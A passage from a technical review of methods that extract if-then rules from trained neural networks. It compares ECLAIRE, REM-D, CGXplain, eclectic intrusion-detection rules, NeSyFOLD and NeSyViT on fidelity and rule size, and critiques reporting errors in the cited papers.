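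They tested it on data from 1,980 patients. For predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, the rules had 92.6% fidelity and the median rule set had 103 rules. For predicting which of two tissue types a tumour belongs to, fidelity was 88.4% and the median rule set had 137 rules. Some of these tissue rules matched known biology. For example, the lobular type is associated with low activity of the gene CDH1, and nearly 80% of the lobular rules that include CDH1 require its activity to be below a threshold. However, the tissue rules were right only 88.6% of the time, while always predicting the more common type would have been right for 91.3% of patients.

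REM-D still replaces conditions one by one, so it can produce a growing number of rules, as DeepRED does. Shams and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of layers and the length of the rules.

### How ECLAIRE works

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced this step. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, works as follows:

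1. Run the training cases through the network, recording every hidden activation and the network's classifications.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the network's classification from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, label every training case "true" or "false" according to whether it meets the rule's entire if-part.
4. Learn rules that predict those labels from the inputs.
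5. Keep the rules that predict "true", and give them the class that the original rule predicted.
6. Pool the rules from all the layers. A new case gets the class with the most votes among the rules it satisfies, or a default class if it satisfies none.

In the example network, which computes "(x1 and x2) or x3", the only hidden layer consists of h1 and h2. With C4.5 as the rule learner, the steps give:

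| Rule from the hidden layer | Class | Same condition in terms of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| h2 > 0.5 | yes | x3 |
| h2 ≤ 0.5 and h1 > 0.5 | yes | not x3 and x1 and x2 |
| h2 ≤ 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.5 | no | not x3 and not x1, or not x3 and x1 and not x2 |

These are the same four rules that C4.5 found from the network's answers alone, so looking at the hidden layer gained nothing.

The small exclusive-or network shows how ECLAIRE can do better. C4.5 finds no useful first split when learning XOR from the inputs, because splitting on either one gains 0 bits. From the hidden activations, it can learn that the class is "no" if h1 is low, "no" if h1 and h2 are both high, and "yes" if h1 is high and h2 is low. The first condition holds only when both inputs are 0, and the second only when both are 1. Because each holds in just one of the four cases, splitting on either input now gains 0.311 bits, and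 C4.5 can describe both conditions in terms of the inputs. The condition for "yes" is still XOR, so C4.5 can't describe it, but the other two rules are enough if "yes" is the default class.

The hidden layer therefore helps by dividing a class into groups that are easier to describe. How often this happens depends on the network.

### Why the rules don't multiply

ECLAIRE grows one new tree for the whole if-part of a rule, so it doesn't combine separate descriptions of the conditions. If two rules from a hidden layer have N₁ and N₂ descriptions in terms of the inputs, they add N₁ + N₂ rules to the final set. In REM-D, if two conditions in the same rule had N₁ and N₂ descriptions, combining them would produce N₁ × N₂ rules.

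The runtime argument follows from the size of a decision tree. A tree grown on N cases has at most N leaves, so each hidden layer yields at most N rules. ECLAIRE grows one more tree for each of them. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, C5.0 takes time proportional to N²m for N cases with m features. With d hidden layers of at most m units, the total is therefore

O(d·N³·m)

ECLAIRE's running time is polynomial, whereas REM-D's grows exponentially with the number of layers. It can also process the layers in parallel because it doesn't need the results from one to start on another.

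A similar argument limits the number of rules. If the rules from a hidden layer are the paths of a single tree, each training case satisfies exactly one of them. Every final rule must cover at least one case that satisfies the rule it came from, so a layer can add no more than N rules, and d layers no more than dN. (C5.0 can also simplify its rules until they overlap, in which case this limit no longer holds exactly.)

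ECLAIRE avoids the growth in rules partly by giving up the ability to combine what it learns from different units. DeepRED can recover the XOR of four inputs from four well-chosen cases because it learns small pieces of the function and joins them. ECLAIRE can't, because a tree grown on four cases has at most three tests on any path, and every correct rule for this function has to mention all four inputs.

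### Results for ECLAIRE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and a purely pedagogical baseline. The baseline trains C5.0 on the inputs, with the network's classifications as labels. They used six data sets:

- an artificial XOR problem with 1,000 cases and ten inputs between 0 and 1, where the class is the XOR of the first two after rounding
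- the two breast cancer problems from the REM-D experiments
- MAGIC, with 19,020 cases of gamma rays and background radiation
- MiniBooNE, with 130,065 particle events
- Letters, with 20,000 examples of the 26 capital letters

The table gives fidelity under five-fold cross-validation, with the average number of rules in brackets, followed by the extraction time.

| Data set | Pedagogical C5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Seconds (C5.0, REM-D, ECLAIRE) |
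|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 88.2% (3,337) | 91.4% (87) | 0.2, 116, 4 |
| Receptor status | 93.0% (22) | 92.3% (1,573) | 94.7% (48) | 21, 155, 61 |
| Tissue type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (71) | 89.4% (30) | 17, 129, 54 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (58) | 81.1% (3,617) | 87.4% (396) | 3, 356, 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1% (151) | 87.3% (1,183) | 94.6% (1,485) | 87, 2,981, 2,931 |
| Letters | 60.3% (468) | 4.0% (13,144) | 55.7% (1,219) | 5, 1,577, 473 |

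ECLAIRE clearly improves on REM-D. It matched or exceeded REM-D's fidelity on every problem, usually with far fewer rules. DeepRED's fidelity was within one point of REM-D's throughout. On the three largest data sets, most settings of REM-D and DeepRED ran past the six-hour limit, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune both heavily, which explains some of the two methods' poor fidelity.

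REM-D's rule sets also varied greatly in size. On receptor status, the standard deviation was 2,936 rules, compared with 15 for ECLAIRE. Shams and colleagues had suggested that some trained networks are easier to interpret than others. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attribute the variation to the substitution step, because small changes in the data change decision trees a lot, and substitution magnifies the differences by multiplying the trees' sizes. The second explanation seems better because ECLAIRE's rule sets varied much less on the same problems, although substitution would also magnify real differences between networks.

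ECLAIRE's advantage over the pedagogical baseline is much smaller. Excluding XOR, its fidelity was 0.1 to 2.0 points higher on four problems and 4.6 points lower on the fifth. It produced 2 to 10 times as many rules and took 3 to 100 times as long, even though it could use up to six processor threads. Each method's figures come from the pruning setting that did best on the test data, so they are probably all somewhat optimistic.

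On XOR the baseline produced a single rule with no conditions, which amounts to guessing. This has a lot to do with C5.0's "winnowing" option, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues always turned on. Winnowing discards inputs that seem unimportant before growing the tree, and in XOR no input seems important on its own. The result is therefore weaker evidence for using the hidden layers than it looks.

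The Letters results also depended heavily on the rule learner. Replacing C5.0 with CART, another algorithm for growing decision trees, raised the pedagogical baseline's fidelity from 60.3% to 85.2%. ECLAIRE, which adds the hidden layers, reached 85.3% with CART but produced 3,706 rules, compared with the baseline's 1,094.

A variant called ECLAIRE* did better. It treats the inputs as one more layer, adding a pedagogical rule set to the others. With CART, it reached 88.8% fidelity on Letters. But ECLAIRE* also combines rules from several sources by voting, and voting alone often improves decision trees. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves liken ECLAIRE to a random forest, which combines by voting many trees trained on altered versions of the same data. A useful control would have been a group of pedagogical trees with as many rules in total as ECLAIRE*.

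One of the accuracies reported for MiniBooNE must be wrong. They are 97.9% for the network and 91.4% for ECLAIRE, a difference of 6.5 points, but at 94.6% fidelity they can differ by at most 5.4. The network's accuracy of 97.9% ± 0.3% is identical to that of the receptor-status network, so it may be a copying error. The error does not affect the comparison between the extraction methods.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation ECLAIRE needed on MiniBooNE, where the network had five hidden layers. Using only every third layer halved the time and the number of rules with little loss of fidelity, so much of the information in the different layers seems to overlap. Using half of the training cases had a similar effect, with a loss of less than 0.5 points. The minimum number of cases C5.0 needs to split a node mattered more, and they had to tune it separately for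 each problem.

### CGXplain: correcting a pedagogical rule set

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) starts from a pedagogical rule set and uses the hidden layers only to correct it, so one can measure what the layers add.

They replace C5.0 with column generation, which treats learning rules as an optimisation problem. The learner starts with a few candidate conjunctions and adds another only if it would improve the solution. The objective penalises errors, the number of rules and the number of conditions, so the user can trade some fidelity for shorter rules.

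The pedagogical version, CGX-ped, learns rules that map inputs to the network's outputs. CGX-dec starts with these rules and then goes through the hidden layers. For each layer, it uses the activations to learn rules that predict where the CGX-ped rules disagree with the network. It then searches for conjunctions of input conditions that match each of these new rules as closely as possible, and keeps them only if they increase fidelity. If none do, the result is the CGX-ped rule set.

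Hemker and colleagues tested both versions on four of ECLAIRE's problems and on FICO, a set of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. The table gives fidelity in per cent and the total number of conditions in the rules.

| Data set | CGX-ped | CGX-dec | Gain in points | CGX-dec conditions | ECLAIRE conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 10 | 263 |
| MAGIC | 90.4 | 91.5 | 1.1 | 12 | 1,513 |
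| Receptor status | 93.7 | 94.7 | 1.0 | 22 | 138 |
| Tissue type | 89.1 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 32 | 75 |
| FICO | 91.1 | 92.4 | 1.3 | 13 | 298 |

CGX-dec used fewer conditions than ECLAIRE without losing fidelity. The reduction was over 80% on every problem except tissue type, where it was 57%. Most of this improvement comes from the new rule learner, because CGX-ped's rules are just as short or shorter. The 12 conditions reported for CGX-dec on MAGIC may be an underestimate, because Hemker and colleagues report the same number for CGX-ped even though CGX-dec added more than two rules on average.

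CGX-ped solved XOR without using the hidden layers, and so did Bayesian Rule Sets, another pedagogical baseline. Bayesian Rule Sets reached 91.3% fidelity, compared with 91.4% for ECLAIRE. When a learner that tests one input at a time fails, access to the hidden layers can help, but so can switching to a different learner. On MAGIC, the pedagogical learner RIPPER had the highest fidelity, 91.9%, but it needed 152 rules.

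Hemker and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers help more on harder problems, where the network is less accurate. FICO, where the network was right just over 70% of the time, had the largest gain, and XOR had none. The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on only five problems, and most of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the hidden layers themselves. CGX-dec gets extra attempts to correct its mistakes and rejects any that don't help on the training data. A pedagogical method could do the same by learning from the inputs where its own rules fail. Hemker and colleagues did not test this.

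Some of their baseline figures look wrong. For FICO, they list ECLAIRE with 66.5% fidelity and 84.9% accuracy, but the network's accuracy was a little over 70% and no CGX, RIPPER or Bayesian rule set exceeded 71.4%. The C5.0 figures show the same pattern, so the fidelity and accuracy columns are probably reversed for both methods. For receptor status, they give pedagogical C5.0 a fidelity of 89.3%, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported 93.0%. Neither problem affects the comparison of CGX-ped with CGX-dec.

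Hemker and colleagues also found that CGXplain produced exactly the same rules each time it was run on the same network, while ECLAIRE's rules changed with the random seed. This consistency is a practical advantage because users have little reason to trust explanations of the same network that differ from run to run.

### Two trees per layer

Ables, Childers and colleagues (2024), in *Eclectic Rule Extraction for Explainability of Deep Neural Network based Intrusion Detection*, wanted rules for networks that distinguish attacks from normal traffic. Data sets in this field can have millions of cases, and they considered the existing implementation of ECLAIRE unsuitable for them. Their simpler algorithm grows only two decision trees for each hidden layer:

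1. The "activation tree" learns to predict the network's classifications from the layer's activations.
2. The algorithm uses the activation tree to label all the training cases.
3. The "input tree" learns to predict those labels from the original inputs. Its paths become the rules.

The final rule set contains the rules from every layer's input tree, without duplicates. A new case gets the class of the first rule it satisfies. ECLAIRE, by contrast, can grow hundreds of trees because it grows a separate one for every rule it finds in a hidden layer.

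Ables and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each on two public data sets. The networks were 93.7% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 93.1% on CIC-IDS-2017. The table shows some of their results. Any limit on leaves applies to each tree.

| Data set | Setting | Rules | Fidelity | Accuracy | Extraction time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | no limit | 2,380 | 99.1% | 93.6% | 1,610 |
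| UNSW-NB15 | 100 leaves | 184 | 98.5% | 93.5% | 212 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 leaves | 19 | 94.7% | 90.9% | 60 |
| UNSW-NB15 | first hidden layer only | 1,391 | 99.0% | 93.6% | 768 |
| UNSW-NB15 | second hidden layer only | 1,396 | 99.0% | 93.6% | 828 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | no limit | 1,686 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 9,504 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 100 leaves | 188 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 1,792 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 10 leaves | 20 | 97.6% | 91.5% | 664 |
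| CIC-IDS-2017 | first hidden layer only | 905 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 4,625 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | second hidden layer only | 909 | 99.9% | 93.1% | 4,837 |

The smaller rule sets are probably the most useful results. On UNSW-NB15, limiting the trees to 100 leaves removed over 90% of the rules and lowered fidelity by only 0.6 points. A set of 2,380 rules averaging almost 16 conditions each is too long for a person to read. For large sets, Ables and colleagues suggest counting how often each rule applies and showing users the most common ones first.

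Using fewer training cases also saved time. On CIC-IDS-2017, a fifth of the training data was enough for 99.9% fidelity and cut extraction time from 9,504 seconds to 877.

The reported rule lengths are less reliable. Ables and colleagues report an average of 4.2 conditions for the 184 rules on UNSW-NB15. A binary tree with about 92 leaves must have an average path length of at least 6.5, so this figure can't be right unless they merged conditions on the same input. The reported average is the same for rules from trees with 10 leaves, so the figure may have been copied from there.

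They also describe the scaling inconsistently. In the introduction they write that running time grows polynomially with the number of layers, and in the results that it grows exponentially. The algorithm builds two trees per layer, so for layers of similar width and trees of similar size, running time should be proportional to the number of layers. Their timings are consistent with this. On UNSW-NB15, the two layers took 768 and 828 seconds separately, a total of 1,596, compared with 1,610 when processed together. On CIC-IDS-2017, they took a total of 9,462 seconds separately and 9,504 together.

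### When this becomes a pedagogical method

Without a limit on the size of the trees, the algorithm makes no real use of the network's interior. This follows from how a feedforward network computes its answer. Write h(x) for the activations of a hidden layer on input x, and g for everything the network does after that layer. The network's classification is

f(x) = g(h(x))

If two cases have the same activations, the network must give them the same class. A decision tree that can grow without limit can therefore keep splitting the training cases until every leaf contains only one class, unless some activations are too close together for the software to distinguish. The activation tree then gives every training case the same label as the network.

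The input tree therefore learns from the original inputs and the network's own classifications, which is the same data a pedagogical method would use. Building the activation tree takes extra time but doesn't change the input tree, whichever hidden layer it uses.

The results of Ables and colleagues fit this explanation. The two layers gave almost the same number of rules, 1,391 and 1,396 on one data set and 905 and 909 on the other, with identical fidelity. Some of the rules differed, since combining the layers removed only some as duplicates. This is still consistent with the explanation, because the scikit-learn software they used can choose at random between equally good splits, and a different split early in a tree can change the splits below it.

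Ables and colleagues ask whether rules from only one hidden layer explain less of the network, and conclude that this is subjective. But with unlimited trees, leaving out a layer loses no information about the network, because neither layer added any beyond the network's answers.

This also weakens their main argument for the method, which is that pedagogical methods can't produce trustworthy rules because they don't use the network's weights. A pedagogical method could have produced their most faithful rule sets in the same way. The 99.9% fidelity on CIC-IDS-2017 mostly shows that an ordinary decision tree can imitate this network very well.

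Internal knowledge can matter when the activation tree has a size limit. It then misclassifies some training cases, and the input tree learns from the altered labels. This has no obvious benefit for fidelity. On the training cases, the best tree of a given size is by definition the one that agrees most often with the network, so training directly on the network's answers makes sense. The altered labels could still help, since learners rarely find the best tree, and simpler labels might produce rules that work better on new cases.

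A direct comparison would settle this, but Ables and colleagues did not include a tree trained on the inputs and the network's classifications. They also left out a tree trained on the true labels, so their results can't show whether accurate rules required the network.

ECLAIRE doesn't become pedagogical in the same way, even with unlimited trees, because its second stage learns which hidden-layer rule a case satisfies, and that is more specific than the case's class. In the small XOR network, the two "no" cases satisfy different rules, so C4.5 can describe them separately. The algorithm by Ables and colleagues would label both cases "no", and the input tree would have to solve the original XOR problem. Their algorithm uses one tree where ECLAIRE uses many, which saves time but loses the grouping that made the hidden layer useful.

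### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ables has since received $155,258 from the US National Science Foundation to extend the method to recurrent networks and make rule extraction more efficient. The project, listed as *CRII*, runs from June 2025 to May 2027. The planned method would extract rules from networks that process traffic as a sequence, so that the rules can reflect patterns over time. Israel (2026) proposes it in the poster *Temporal Eclectic Rule Extraction*, whose summary gives no results.

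The same problem could arise if the new method keeps the same two trees. A recurrent network's answer at each step is also a function of its hidden activations, so an unlimited activation tree would again reproduce the network's answers. But the activations also contain a summary of earlier inputs, and rules that kept this information would include something a tree trained only on the current input could not learn.

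Other recent methods also apply a rule learner to a hidden layer but represent the layer differently. *LogicXGNN* (2025) explains graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of connected points, such as the atoms of a molecule. It first reduces the hidden activations to yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, and records in a table which predicates hold for each training graph. It then trains a decision tree on this table to reproduce the network's predictions. The table includes only graphs that the network classifies correctly, so, as with Re-RX, the rules are not designed to reproduce the network's mistakes.

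*NEUROLOGIC* (2025) also uses hidden predicates and aims to make rule extraction practical for modern deep networks. It describes earlier methods, including ECLAIRE and CGXplain, as typically limited to very small networks because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes. ECLAIRE's worst-case runtime is in fact polynomial, but it was tested only on very small networks, the largest of which had 248 hidden units.

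Two papers from 2026 apply the idea to language models. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* uses clustering to replace the continuous activations between blocks of the network with a small number of discrete states. The token from which the model reads its answer has 16 possible states, and the others have 64. A rule learner then builds rules from these states, with at most six conditions in each conjunction.

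*J-Miner* (2026) explains language models fine-tuned to classify text. It translates the hidden activations at selected layers into words from the model's vocabulary and keeps the highest-ranked ones. If the same word appears at several layers or positions, *J-Miner* counts it as one event. It therefore combines the layers before learning any rules, whereas ECLAIRE learns rules from each layer separately and combines them afterwards. The words in *J-Miner*'s rules are only labels for these events, so "not refund" would mean that "refund" was not among the highest-ranked words, regardless of what the text said about refunds.

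## Rules stated in features the network has learned

Most of the methods described so far translate what they find in the hidden layers back into conditions on the inputs. This suits data in which every input has a meaning, such as the duration of a loan or the activity of a gene, but it works badly for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a condition such as "the red value of pixel 9,041 is above 0.4" means little because the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. Text raises a similar difficulty because a word's contribution depends on the words around it. Some methods therefore stop at a hidden layer and state their rules in terms of the network's learned features.

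In the small exclusive-or network, one rule over the hidden units, "if h1 and not h2, then yes", can replace two rules over the inputs. But this rule helps only a reader who knows what h1 and h2 stand for, so methods that produce such rules also have to give the meanings of the hidden units.

### TreeView

Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues (2016), in *TreeView*, use groups of hidden units as terms. Their method has four steps:

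1. Sort the units of a hidden layer into groups, called factors, so that the units in a factor have similar activations across the training set.
2. For each factor, divide the training cases into clusters according to the activations of its units.
3. Describe each case by its cluster labels, one per factor, and grow a decision tree that imitates the network using only those labels.
4. For each factor, train a random forest to predict the cluster label from the original inputs.

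In the first example network, which computes "(x1 and x2) or x3", h1 and h2 would each form a factor with a low and a high cluster. The tree would output "yes" if either factor is high. The forests would learn that one factor is high when x1 and x2 are both 1, and that the other is high when x3 is 1.

For a single case, TreeView shows which classes each factor in turn rules out. Thiagarajan and colleagues demonstrated it on 2,310 small regions of outdoor images, each with 19 attributes and one of seven classes. For one region, the first factor ruled out grass, path, sky and window, but ruling out cement took three more factors. For a window that the network misclassified, the factors could not separate "window" from "foliage".

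The network was 96% accurate and the tree apparently 94%. Thiagarajan and colleagues don't report fidelity, but if both figures come from the same cases, it must lie between 90% and 98%. The fourth step is a greater weakness, because TreeView predicts a new case's cluster labels with the random forests instead of reading them from the network, and a random forest is itself hard to interpret. The reader sees only a ranking of the inputs each forest relied on.

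### A tree that only seems to use hidden features

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list TreeView next to NNKX, a system Bondarenko, Aleksejeva and colleagues presented in *Classification Tree Extraction from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), which they describe as building knowledge of the last hidden layer into a decision tree. That description suggests rules about hidden features, but *Development of Knowledge Extraction Methodology From Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Bondarenko, 2020) gives a different account. NNKX prunes the network, then works back from the output layer, grouping each unit's values into clusters as long as accuracy holds up. At the inputs, the cluster boundaries mark values where the network's decision may change, and the tree may split only at those values. The finished rules therefore use ordinary inputs, and the hidden layers only restrict where the tree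 can split, much as Re-RX restricts which inputs it can use.

The trees were more accurate than published C4.5 results on six of nine small data sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two. One of those two was Monks 2, where the tree was 59.5% accurate and the pruned network 64.4%. C4.5's single-leaf tree, which gives every case the same answer, was 67% accurate. Al Iqbal's network was almost perfect on this problem, so poor training probably explains most of the failure.

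### How NeSyFOLD turns image filters into rules

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of weights. It slides each filter across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and records the response at every position in a feature map. Filters in late layers often respond to recognisable things such as beds or bathtubs. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses these filters as the terms of its rules, which replace everything after the last convolutional layer.

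First they reduce each filter to on or off. They summarise a feature map by its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Filter k is on for an image if the norm exceeds

θ(k) = 0.6 × mean(k) + 0.7 × sd(k)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the filter's norms over the training images. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, the threshold is 8.8, so an image with an average response counts as "on". This happens whenever the standard deviation is less than four sevenths of the mean. The formula ignores the classes, so the threshold may miss the point at which the response starts to matter for the classification. CRED avoids this problem by letting C4.5 choose the cuts.

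The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M turns this table into default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. Examples are "X flies if X is a bird, unless X is a penguin" and the exclusive-or rule above. FOLD-SE-M adds conditions to a rule so that it covers images of the target class and avoids the others. If the rule still covers some wrong images, FOLD-SE-M swaps the two groups and runs again to learn the exceptions. One setting limits the ratio of false to true positives for the main part of a rule, and another sets the minimum number of images a rule must cover.

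A typical rule is "class 2 if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off, unless exception 1 applies". A separate rule defines the exception. The rules form an ordered list, and an image gets the class of the first rule it satisfies.

The last step is to name the filters. For each filter in the rules, Padalkar and colleagues take the ten images with the strongest responses and keep the regions where the feature map is high. They compare these regions with hand-made masks that show which object each pixel belongs to. A concept's score is the share of the highlighted pixels that belong to it, summed over the ten images and rescaled. They name the filter after the highest-scoring concept and any others within a chosen margin of its score. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives "cabinets1 door1". The appended numbers distinguish filters that would otherwise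 share a name.

Padalkar and colleagues call this score "intersection over union", but it leaves out the parts of an object that lie outside the highlighted region. It probably favours large objects, since an imprecise highlight in an image of a bedroom is more likely to overlap the bed than the lamp.

They describe NeSyFOLD as decompositional. It is eclectic by the definition used here, because the rule learner works from hidden activations.

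### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on VGG16, a standard image network, using photographs of places and of German traffic signs. They also retrained each network with Elite BackProp, a method that strengthens a few filters for each class and suppresses the rest. The columns marked "sparse" give the results for the retrained networks. Accuracy and fidelity are percentages, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the total number of conditions in the rules.

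| Problem | Classes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rule accuracy, sparse | Fidelity | Fidelity, sparse | Conditions | Conditions, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 97 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 28 | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 3 | 94 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 87 | 49 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 96 | 92 | 91 | 94 | 92 | 26 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 89 | 79 | 78 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 23 |
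| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85 | 64 | 67 | 67 | 70 | 131 | 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 70 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 131 | 65 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 418 | 99 |

The rules describe the network fairly well when there are two or three classes, but with ten classes they disagree with it more than half the time. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the information lost when filters become on-or-off conditions. The traffic-sign result for sparse training is also unstable, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

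NeSyFOLD and ERIC, an earlier system by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, both extract rules from filters. NeSyFOLD's rules were more accurate on every problem in the comparison and had 120 conditions on average, compared with 211 for ERIC. NeSyFOLD's reported average fidelity was also eight points higher, but ERIC's average omits two of the easier problems, for which no figure was available. On the five problems that both averages cover, NeSyFOLD's lead is under four points without sparse training and about seven with it.

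Later work tries to prevent the loss of information by changing how the network is trained. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a training penalty that pushes filter outputs towards two values and ties filters to particular classes. It reports rule sets that are 53% smaller and 9% more accurate than those of earlier methods, and within about 3% of the original network's accuracy.

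### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. They have no filters that could serve as ready-made terms. NeSyViT, from Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore trains new ones. It removes the transformer's final classification layer and passes the 768 numbers that summarise the image to a new layer of 128 units, with outputs between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

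- a contrastive penalty, which is low when images of the same class have similar outputs and images of different classes have dissimilar ones
- an entropy penalty, −z log z − (1 − z) log(1 − z) for each output z, which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1
- a sparsity penalty, which is the average output and so keeps most units near 0

After training, NeSyViT rounds the outputs to 0 or 1 and gives them to FOLD-SE-M. The outputs are already close to those values, so rounding loses little information. Padalkar and Gupta used the same problems as before and compared the rules with an unmodified transformer.

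| Problem | Classes | Transformer accuracy | NeSyViT accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 2 | 99 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| The same and kitchen | 3 | 98 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 97 | 99 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 91 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 90 | 98 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 76 | 94 | 10 | 14 |
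| Traffic signs | 43 | 99 | 98 | 43 | 51 |

These striking numbers are probably not evidence of successful rule extraction. The unmodified transformer never had the 128-unit layer, so the rules describe a new classifier rather than the one it replaced. Padalkar and Gupta accordingly don't report fidelity. The gain in accuracy may come from the training penalties rather than the rules. A comparison with an ordinary classifier trained on the same 128 outputs would settle this, but their tables don't include one.

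The number of rules equals the number of classes on six of the seven problems, and most rules have a single condition. The contrastive penalty makes this more likely because it trains the units to distinguish the classes. A rule such as "bedroom if bed1" may therefore mean only "bedroom if the bedroom unit is on". If so, the rules are short because the transformer has already done the classification, and they explain very little of how it did so.

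Padalkar and Gupta also compare the change in accuracy with NeSyFOLD's, which they report as an average loss of 10.14 points. But every figure in their column of NeSyFOLD losses equals the network's accuracy minus the *fidelity* of the sparse NeSyFOLD rules. Subtracting the rules' accuracy instead gives an average loss of 12.3 points. The correction favours NeSyViT, though the two systems still differ in their networks and training procedures.

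*J-Miner* and the hard-logic method for language models, both described in the previous section, also state their rules in learned features, so the same question arises about what those features mean.

### Short rules that mean little

The main objection to all these methods is that a hidden unit may take part in several features, and a feature may be spread over several units. Craven raised the same objection to reading a network's weights directly. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that units and features don't match one to one because networks often represent more features than they have units. Networks can do this by overlapping the features, which is called superposition.

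Suppose that every image contains one object, and that two hidden units respond like this:

| Object | u1 | u2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1 | 0 | other |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | other |
| Car | 1 | 1 | street |

A rule learner would find "if u1 and u2, then street", which has two conditions and 100% fidelity. But if u1 happens to respond most strongly to beds and u2 to trees, a naming procedure could turn this into "if bed and tree, then street". No image contains both a bed and a tree, and the rule leaves out cars. Measuring fidelity and counting conditions would not reveal the mistake.

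This happens in practice. For the problem with bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, NeSyViT's three rules are:

1. Bedroom if "bed1".
2. Bathroom if not "water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1".
3. Kitchen if "refrigerator2".

The rules are 99% accurate. Their order explains the odd second rule, since an image without a bed or kitchen equipment must be a bathroom. But when Padalkar and Gupta checked the images on which the labels were based, they found that only the "bed" unit responded consistently to what its label names. The other two units responded to mixtures of features, and Padalkar and Gupta accept that some of the labels are misleading.

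Training the network so that fewer units are active can reduce the problem. Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, did this for small networks by adding a training term that pushes hidden activation vectors apart. This produced fewer rules on four data sets without losing accuracy. With NeSyFOLD, sparse training cut the average number of different filters in the rules from 63 to 20. The labels also matched the highlighted regions more often, even though each label named fewer concepts. This closer match is better evidence than shorter rules alone, because it concerns what the filters respond to. But the rules describe the retrained network, which may work differently from the original.

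Sparse autoencoders aim to separate the features without changing the original network. They learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, with a penalty on the sum of the feature values. In the example, suppose the bed feature is the direction (1, 0), the tree feature (0, 1) and the car feature (0.71, 0.71), each of length 1. The activations for a car, (1, 1), could be rebuilt as one part bed and one part tree, with a penalty of 2, or as 1.41 parts car, with a penalty of 1.41. The penalty favours the second, and a rule learner could then find "if car, then street".

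NeSyViT uses only the sparsity penalty from sparse autoencoders. Its new layer has fewer units than its input summary, and it is trained to separate the classes rather than to reconstruct the transformer's activations. Its units that mix concepts are therefore weak evidence against giving a rule learner the features of a real sparse autoencoder.

Combining units can help when a concept is spread over several of them. TreeView combines units into factors, and NeSyFOLD-G, from *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), groups filters whose feature maps have a high cosine similarity. But grouping similar units doesn't separate the concepts within a unit. In the example, u1 and u2 have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 over the three images, so a method that groups very similar units would not group them, and each would still respond to two objects.

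*Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) divides an image network into a part that extracts features and a part that classifies them, then fits a tree that imitates the second part. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold. A single test, "u1 + u2 > 1.5", would pick out the cars. This approach is more flexible because one test can combine units that respond differently, but someone still has to work out what the sum represents.

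Concept labels are the most direct way to explain what a learned feature means, and the hardest to evaluate. Padalkar and colleagues checked NeSyFOLD's labels by hand, using only test images that the rules classified correctly. They counted a label as right if at least one of its concepts was visible in the highlighted region. Wider margins gave better results because they put more concepts in each label, which makes it more likely to include a correct one. The label "bed or car" is never wrong for u1, but the reader still has to work out that the rule is about cars. A stricter check would be to remove the object from the image and see whether the unit switches off. According to Padalkar and Gupta, a 2025 system called VisionLogic uses causal tests to connect units with visual concepts.

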